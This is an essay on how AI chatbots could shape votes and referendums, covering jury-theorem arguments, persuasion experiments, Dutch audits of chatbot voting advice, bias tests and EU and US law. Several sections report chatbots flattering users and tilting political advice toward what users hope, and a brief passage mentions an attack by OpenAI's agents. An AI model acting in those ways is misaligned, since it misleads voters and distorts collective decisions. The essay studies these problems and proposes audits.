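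A careful voter might ask several chatbots. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies the theorem to this situation. If the voter asks three independent systems that are each right 60% of the time and all three agree, their shared answer is right about 77% of the time. But if the three systems always give the same answer, the second and third add no information, and the figure stays at 60%, even though she sees three matching answers in both cases.

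Disagreement is normal even among reliable, independent advisers. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will dissent about 61% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues suggest that researchers look for a "dissent deficit", meaning less disagreement than independent advisers would show. Researchers would have to allow for easy questions and for differences in advisers' accuracy, since either can also produce a deficit. Sasahara and colleagues cite measurements in which leading models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 38% of multiple-choice questions. These figures show that the models are not copies of one another, but they don't show how often all the models would omit the right of appeal.

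### Estlund's defence of following a leader

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994) that critics are too quick to assume that a common source ruins the theorem. The theorem requires one voter's being right to be independent of another's being right, and two people with the same adviser can still meet that condition. In his example, an opinion leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters would each be right 55% of the time on their own. By choosing well when to agree with the leader, they raise their accuracy to 60% while remaining independent in the required sense. An electorate of such voters would decide better than it would without the leader.

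Whether votes stay independent depends on how people defer. A voter who agrees with a 70%-accurate leader in a random 70% of cases is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and independence fails. In ordinary cases, where leader and voters both do better than chance, Estlund requires voters to be right at least as often as they agree with the leader, which here means 70% of the time. To do that, they have to add some judgement of their own, like a newspaper reader who usually accepts the editorials but can tell when commercial pressure has distorted one. Pete adds no judgement of his own, but Omar might meet the condition if he checks the chatbot's claims about waiting times and rejects the bad ones.

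The example is hard to extend from two voters to thousands. When the leader is wrong, the two voters are either both right or both wrong. They are independent overall only because, when the leader is right, they are both right less often than they would be by chance. Estlund concedes that such a balance would be strange in a real vote and offers a second example that comes closer to avoiding it.

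However, a large electorate can still decide well without full independence. Suppose residents are right 65% of the time when the chatbot is right and 52% of the time when it is wrong, and are otherwise independent. Their mistakes are correlated, but 20,000 of them would almost always reach the right decision, because more than half can be expected to be right even when the chatbot is wrong. So Estlund's conclusion can hold without strict independence, provided that people notice when a chatbot is wrong. But participants in the persuasion experiments were poor at spotting false claims.

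Better chatbots don't necessarily solve the problem. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) argues that the theorem can fail when a leader's opinions are reliable, because the leader can make voters' beliefs correlated. In an extreme case, all 1,001 voters would copy a chatbot that was right 90% of the time. Each voter would have a good reason to copy, since their own accuracy would rise from 55% to 90%. But the majority would now be wrong whenever the chatbot was, so its accuracy would fall from 99.9% to 90%, and it would err about a hundred times as often.

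### When there is no right answer

All of this assumes that one option is correct whatever the voters think. That is true of some parts of the referendum. For example, the agents will wrongly refuse some share of claims, and a resident's estimate of that share can be too high or too low. But the council can't look up how many days of waiting are worth forty jobs.

Each voter might have a limit on how many extra days of waiting they would accept to keep the caseworkers. The agents would cut waiting times by about 40 days, so someone with a limit of 50 days votes no and someone with a limit of 20 votes yes. If chatbots emphasise the hardship of waiting and lower everyone's limit by two days, every resident whose limit was between 40 and 42 days switches to yes and nobody switches to no. None of them has made a factual mistake, and it would be odd to call the new result less accurate. But the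 vote now gives more weight to the priorities of people waiting for money and less to those of caseworkers and applicants with complicated cases. Whoever decided what the chatbots should emphasise has helped to set that balance for the whole town.

Defenders of the theorem have a partial answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that facts about what is right need not exist apart from human beings and could come from a society's shared standards, as long as the society formed those standards before the decision. It adds that political questions are often just ambiguous, since voters may be deciding what serves the public good or what would satisfy the most citizens. The second question has an answer. But if chatbots change what citizens want during the campaign, they change that answer along with the votes. As with a self-ratifying choice, a majority that matches the answer then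 no longer shows that the vote tracked anything independent of the influence.

### Whether AI makes views more alike

Much of chatbots' influence on a vote may cancel out if they reinforce what each user already thinks, but not if they draw users towards the same position.

AI can bring people's opinions closer together when instructed to. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans how strongly the United States should support Ukraine, on a seven-point scale. One group talked to a chatbot that had instructions and arguments for moving them towards the midpoint. The other group's chatbot discussed the subject but tried not to change their opinions. The first chatbot brought people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the second did, and some of the effect lasted a month. The gap between liberals and conservatives in the first group shrank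 by 15%.

Most participants did not change their answers, and someone who moved only from 7 to 6 would probably still vote the same way. The experiment also excluded people who started at the midpoint, and those people may decide a close referendum.

In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter gave the same arguments to a chatbot, to human persuaders paid a bonus for success, and to readers as a plain list. He found no significant difference among the three methods in how close people ended up to the middle. So the convergence seems to be due more to the arguments than to AI, and Walter had chosen the middle as the target. A company could presumably choose one end of the scale instead.

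Research on AI models gives some reason to expect convergence without such instructions. Anthis and colleagues, who ran the DeepMind study of AI representatives, cite a finding by Zhang and others (2025) that leading models reflect a fairly narrow range of human values. They also cite an experiment by Taubenfeld and others (2024) in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated. Ashery and others (2025) found that groups of agents developed collective biases that no single agent had shown. If Ruth and the caseworker sent AI representatives to a meeting, the two agents might end up agreeing because they ran on the same model. But these findings are about models, and people who use a chatbot with a narrow range of values need not end up with the same narrow range.

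### Chatbots that flatter their users

Many researchers worry about the opposite effect. AI systems are often sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and favour whatever view they already seem to hold. A resident who says she leans towards the agents would hear mostly arguments for them, while a neighbour who leans towards the caseworkers would hear mostly arguments for the caseworkers, and both would become more certain.

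In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with 1,510 Americans. Each participant faced ten of thirty decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and said which way they were leaning. Before the final choice, participants either had no chat, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them confident in their leaning.

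The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Averaged across the tasks, it gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. With the more sycophantic chatbot, they ended up further apart than with the ordinary one, but not significantly further apart than without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

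The likely explanation is that even a flattering answer contains something the user had not considered. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot made users' choices somewhat more accurate. The effect may not be limited to one chatbot, since the ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models. Users found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable.

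Few of the thirty decisions resembled a political campaign. One asked about an invented policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation, an issue on which people have no party loyalty to defend. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and others (2025) studied more divisive subjects and found that standard models did not change attitudes to four political issues, but deliberately sycophantic models sometimes did. Using a classic puzzle about number sequences, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found signs that AI can strengthen people's habit of looking for evidence that confirms a guess. Sycophancy can therefore reinforce opinions, but the broadest experiment suggests that the information in the answers usually outweighs it.

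A smaller gap between supporters and opponents means less polarisation, but it doesn't show that influences cancel out in a vote. Suppose supporters of the agents rate them 80 out of 100 and an equal number of opponents rate them 20. If chatbots move the two groups to 70 and 30, the gap shrinks from 60 points to 40 and the average stays at 50. If they leave supporters at 80 and move opponents to 40, the gap also shrinks to 40, but the average rises to 60. A measure of polarisation would fall equally in both cases, though only the second involves a net push towards the agents.

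Even pure flattery would cancel out only if both sides used chatbots equally, which is unlikely in a vote about AI. Suppose 4,000 residents consult a chatbot, of whom 2,600 already favour the agents and 1,400 favour the caseworkers. If its encouragement gets an extra 5% of each group to vote, the agents gain 130 votes and the caseworkers 70, which puts the agents 60 votes ahead of where they would have been, even though the chatbot treated both sides alike.

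## Whether political advice from chatbots can be made fair

A chatbot that flatters supporters and opponents equally is fair by one definition, because it treats them alike. But a voter might also call an answer fair because it is true, or because it suits what she cares about, and no chatbot can always meet all three definitions.

Suppose Ruth's country holds a referendum on whether to ban companies from training more capable AI models for a year. Ruth asks a chatbot how she should vote.

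| Idea of fairness | What the chatbot does | What Ruth may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Gives each side 150 words | A sense of which claims are well supported |
| Accuracy | Says how good the evidence for each claim is | Equal treatment, if one side makes more false claims |
| Matching | Asks what she cares about and names the vote that fits | Any challenge to what she already thinks |
| Declining | Explains the ballot paper and refuses to recommend a vote | Help that she may not find elsewhere |

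Equal space and accuracy conflict when one side says something false. Opponents might claim that the measure would switch off AI tools that hospitals already use, although it covers only the training of new models. If the chatbot repeats the claim without comment, it helps the opponents, and if it corrects the claim, their side of the answer looks worse. The chatbot also has to decide which positions count as sides, because there can be more than two. Some citizens want a permanent ban, for example, while others would let companies continue if outside evaluators approved each step.

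Accuracy is only a partial test of whether the advice is fair, because the main disagreements are about the future. Nobody knows whether a year would be long enough to make the next models safer, or whether a rival country would use that time to catch up. The chatbot could truthfully start with the July attack by OpenAI's agents or with patients waiting for new drugs, and the choice might affect Ruth's vote.

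Matching a recommendation to Ruth's priorities seems to respect her judgement, but it also requires a forecast of what a pause would do. If she says that preventing accidents matters most, the chatbot may recommend voting yes. Someone with the same priority could vote no because she expects a pause to help less careful developers. Declining to recommend a vote avoids that problem, but a chatbot that declines can still influence voters, as the summary from Ruth's first chatbot influenced her. Refusals may also disadvantage some voters more than others. Erikson notes that conventional online voting aids mostly attract people who are already educated and interested in politics.

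Politicians seem to want several kinds of fairness at once. Roughly half of those interviewed for *Enhancing Voting Advice Applications* (2026) stressed that developers should summarise the parties' arguments without rating their quality. Most would accept some use of AI if its information was accurate, neutral and clearly sourced. If a party's argument rested on a false claim, a developer could not both keep the information accurate and avoid rating the argument.

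### What the Dutch tests found

Matching is easiest to test in an election, because parties publish their positions. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat profiles of typical voters for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice. It compared the results with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that ask voters some 30 questions and show which parties are closest to their answers. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) report in *Fact check* that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56% of cases. If each of the 15 parties had the same number of profiles, a perfect adviser would have put one of those two first about 13% of the time.

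For one chatbot the share was over 80%, according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt*. The chatbots almost never put the centre-right CDA or the farmers' party BBB first, even for profiles that matched those parties exactly. They also rarely recommended D66, a centrist party that later won the most votes. A chatbot that recommended left-wing parties to half its users and right-wing parties to the other half would look balanced on a simple measure of partisan slant, but it would give poor advice to nearly everyone in the centre.

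TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* reports that the authority blamed the way chatbots operate and did not accuse anyone of rigging the answers. The authority's project manager, Joost van der Burgt, suggested that a model may pick whichever party seems a safe choice for a user's end of the spectrum, and that it may confuse parties with similar programmes. The authority told voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and asked companies to stop their chatbots from giving it.

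The authority repeated the exercise before the municipal elections of March 2026, adding Claude to the list. Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies* reports that the chatbots declined only 7% of requests for advice. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP*, local parties made up 1% of the chatbots' first choices, although they had won 36% of the vote at the previous municipal elections. Vote share is an imperfect benchmark because the right advice depends on who is asking, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The authority thinks the models were trained on too little text about local parties. This time it said that voters could use chatbots to help summarise manifestos if they checked anything important.

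Purpose-built voting tools can be worse. Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), a note by Dutch interior ministry officials, describes local reports of AI voting aids that listed nonexistent parties and asked about matters outside a council's powers. The creator of one, keus.nl, took it offline and called it an interesting experiment with too many flaws.

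Researchers in Denmark tested several models in February and March 2026 and reached a similar conclusion, that chatbots are biased and people should not use them for political advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). In the United States, NPR reported just before the midterms that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. Chatbots had seldom recommended candidates in the Princeton audit, which used fixed questions.

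Better design could fix some of these faults. For the German election of February 2025, Michel Schimpf and colleagues built Wahl.Chat, which answers from party manifestos and tells users when a party has taken no position. Schimpf admits that a determined user can still push it into a biased answer. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped to develop a Dutch chatbot that uses answers written by researchers to explain difficult terms. This prevents it from inventing a party, but it can't answer questions the researchers didn't anticipate.

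### Why a chatbot might say what a voter hopes to hear

Even a chatbot with perfect information might give biased advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which an AI adviser knows more than the user about a fact that affects which choice is best. In Ruth's referendum, that fact could be how far a one-year slowdown would cut the risk of a serious accident. The adviser aims both to be accurate and to make the user believe she is well off, so it has a reason to tilt its answer towards what she would like to believe.

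A sophisticated user expects the chatbot to tilt its answers toward what she hopes and allows for it, but she still learns less. If the chatbot tells her that a slowdown would help "a lot" whether the evidence is strong or only fair, she can't tell which it is. A naive user believes the flattering answer. Two naive users with opposite hopes can therefore come away with opposite beliefs about the same fact, which increases polarisation.

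A simplified example, which is not Egorov and Sonin's own model, shows why it matters what she believed beforehand. Suppose a slowdown would really cut the risk by 10 points and Ruth hopes the figure is 20. She takes the average of her earlier estimate and the chatbot's answer. The chatbot chooses its answer, r, to make this sum as small as possible:

(r − 10)² + (b − 20)²

Here b is what she believes afterwards. The first term is a penalty for inaccuracy and the second a penalty for disappointing her.

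| Ruth's earlier estimate | Chatbot's answer | Her belief afterwards | Her belief if the answer had been 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| 10 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

In the first row she already believes what she hopes, so an honest answer would leave her belief only 5 points short of her hope. In the second row it would leave her 10 points short, and the chatbot exaggerates twice as much. She ends up further from the truth in the first row, but most of that error comes from what she already believed. Egorov and Sonin likewise find that political distortion matters most when preferences and prior beliefs diverge. This runs against the usual worry about echo chambers, that flattery does the most harm to people who already believe what they want to.

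They also find that better-informed users get more informative and less slanted advice, so the people who most need help may get the worst advice. Teaching everyone to be sceptical is only a partial remedy, because more sophisticated users interpret the adviser's messages better, but their sophistication can also make those messages less informative.

The model does not show that real chatbots behave this way. Companies do train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards pleasing replies, but in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment the information in a flattering chatbot's answers outweighed the flattery. Egorov and Sonin suggest how an auditor could check. She can't change the true effect of a slowdown, but she can have test users state different hopes and beliefs, varying each separately, and work out from the changes in the answers how closely the chatbot follows the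 facts.

The result is a problem for matching, because a chatbot that asks Ruth what she wants before advising her gets the information it needs to flatter her. It might do better to give her the facts first and then ask about her priorities.

### How developers test for even-handedness

Developers mostly measure something closer to equal treatment. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposite sides of the same issue. For example, one request might ask for an essay in favour of pausing AI and the other for an essay against it. A Claude model compared the two replies for depth, willingness to help and number of caveats. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An OpenAI model checked the answers for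 five faults, including presenting an opinion as the model's own, covering only one side and refusing without good reason.

These tests can detect when a chatbot writes three good paragraphs for one side and a single half-hearted one for the other, but they don't measure whether its advice is good. In Anthropic's test, models from the Gemini and Grok families scored above 95%, slightly ahead of Claude, only weeks after the Dutch authority had reported that chatbots from both families were failing to match voters with parties. Two essays could also be equally thorough and both leave out the same option, such as allowing training to continue under inspection.

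OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so the rate among answers to political questions could be higher. That rate would be a better measure.

In both cases the company chose the questions and used one of its own models to grade the answers. Anthropic repeated its grading with an OpenAI model and published the test so that others could run it, which makes the result easier to trust. Universities and regulators have run the independent checks. They see only what any user can see, and most of their checks last a few weeks around an election.

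### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The techniques must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to cause it. The ban might cover a vendor's chatbot that lied to thousands of voters, though a court would have to decide whether a misinformed vote is a significant harm. It would almost certainly not cover a truthful answer that mentions the drawbacks last.

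Since August 2026 the Act has also required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI for text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that they used it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Neither duty would have helped Ruth, who knew that she was using a chatbot but didn't know why it had put the waiting times first.

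The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to be used to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. Such systems must meet standards of accuracy, documentation and human oversight. A general-purpose chatbot is not intended for this use, so it may fall outside the category even if millions of people ask it how to vote. The Dutch authority wants systems that give voting advice to meet the high-risk rules. But the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

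The Dutch interior minister said in answer to parliamentary questions that no body in the Netherlands had the power to act against unreliable or opaque AI voting aids (Bikker and Heerma, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2026). The government had kept out of voting aids altogether because it has to stay neutral in elections, but he was now looking into whether it should take a role.

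EU rules on political advertising, in force since October 2025, require an advertisement to disclose who paid for it and how the advertiser used personal data to target it. Advertisers may target people online only with their explicit consent. The rules would probably apply if the vendor paid to promote a yes vote in Ruth's first referendum. An ordinary chatbot answer is not an advertisement, because nobody pays for it. Compliance is also patchy. Security.NL's *AP stuurt politieke partijen waarschuwingsbrief wegens gerichte reclame* reports that before the Dutch municipal elections, the data protection authority saw about forty cases in which parties had probably broken the targeting rules, and sent warning letters. At that point the media authority was only the intended supervisor of the transparency rules, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site.

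The United States regulates the neutrality of language models through government purchasing. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers of these models may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Guidance issued in December 2025 told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. The order doesn't regulate what the same companies' chatbots tell the public, and a rule that did would be hard to defend under the First Amendment.

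### How people judge a campaign that uses AI

Campaigns may limit their own use of AI if voters dislike it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read a short description of a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk. The description, assigned at random, said whether the campaign meant to inform or to persuade, and whether the conversation would be with a human campaigner or a chatbot. The table gives the average differences on seven-point scales.

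| Judgement | Persuading rather than informing (US / UK) | AI rather than human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to my freedom of opinion | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| I would avoid campaigns in future | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Poor view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |

People thus felt threatened mainly by the attempt to persuade them, but they held the use of AI against the organisation at least as much. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the penalty for a persuasive chatbot to exceed the sum of the separate penalties for persuasion and for using AI. They found no sign of this in the United States, and in Britain the combined penalty was smaller than the sum on four of six measures. People who saw AI as risky reacted more strongly, so using chatbots might hurt a campaign about slowing AI more than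 a campaign about parking.

Despite their disapproval, people were no less willing to talk to the chatbot than to a human. But they were imagining a conversation after about twenty seconds of reading, and a real one might have changed their minds in either direction.

The penalty depends on people knowing that a campaign uses AI, so campaigns have a reason to hide it. Researchers tracked posts by parties and candidates in 30 municipalities during the Dutch municipal campaign and found that 90% of the AI election content had no label (University of Amsterdam, *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label*, 2026). The AI Act's disclosure duties did not yet apply, so the figure shows what campaigns do when labels are mostly voluntary.

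### Who should define neutrality

A label saying "AI" probably does little to protect a voter's judgement, since it made no difference in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Disclosing an intent to persuade weakened the effect in the British experiment, so it would be more useful to disclose who is behind a chatbot and what they want. But there is often no such intent behind ordinary answers, which leaves little to disclose.

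Limits on advertising will matter more if companies sell space inside chatbots' answers. Erikson reports that OpenAI has been testing advertisements in ChatGPT and warns that campaigns could buy sponsored content there. However, the EU's strict requirements led major platforms to stop accepting political advertisements altogether. Under similar rules, the caseworkers' union might be unable to buy an advertisement responding to what chatbots are telling voters.

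The four chatbots in the Dutch tests came from several companies but favoured the same two national parties and overlooked local ones, so a choice of providers would have helped voters little. A centrist voter could have tried all four without any of them recommending her party.

Audits can reveal such shared faults. Erikson proposes that companies write policies on voting advice and that independent auditors check both the policies and the advice. The auditors could come from a non-partisan agency, universities or firms that the companies hire, though hired firms would have a reason to please the companies. Publicity alone may not be enough. In October 2025 the Dutch authority asked companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but five months later chatbots still gave it in 93% of cases.

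If regulators get more power over chatbots' political answers, someone in government has to define neutrality. The American order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it forbids. Its supporters can reply that companies had built in their own slant and that the government, as a buyer, may set terms. A later administration could use the same power to define neutrality the opposite way. Trump has rejected slowing AI down, so the government is also a party to that dispute. Officials who shared his view could decide that warnings about advanced AI are ideology, and a company that depended on federal contracts might soften its chatbot's answers without being asked.

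Brazil's ban on chatbot voting advice leaves officials less discretion, because they only have to decide whether a chatbot recommended a vote. Erikson objects that the ban denies some voters help they need. The Dutch authority's method is a reasonable compromise. The authority tested whether chatbots recommended each party to the voter profiles that matched it, without judging which party was best, so left-wing and right-wing governments could run the same test and expect the same result.

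A referendum on slowing AI has no party programmes to match. The election commission could instead ask the registered campaigns on each side to list the ten points they most want voters to know, and have researchers measure how often each chatbot mentions them and whether it gets them right. Officials would publish the scores without approving any of the points. Somebody would still have to decide which groups may register. If only the two main campaigns could, the audit would mostly leave out people who want a permanent ban or inspections instead of a pause, just as the chatbots' advice mostly left out local parties.
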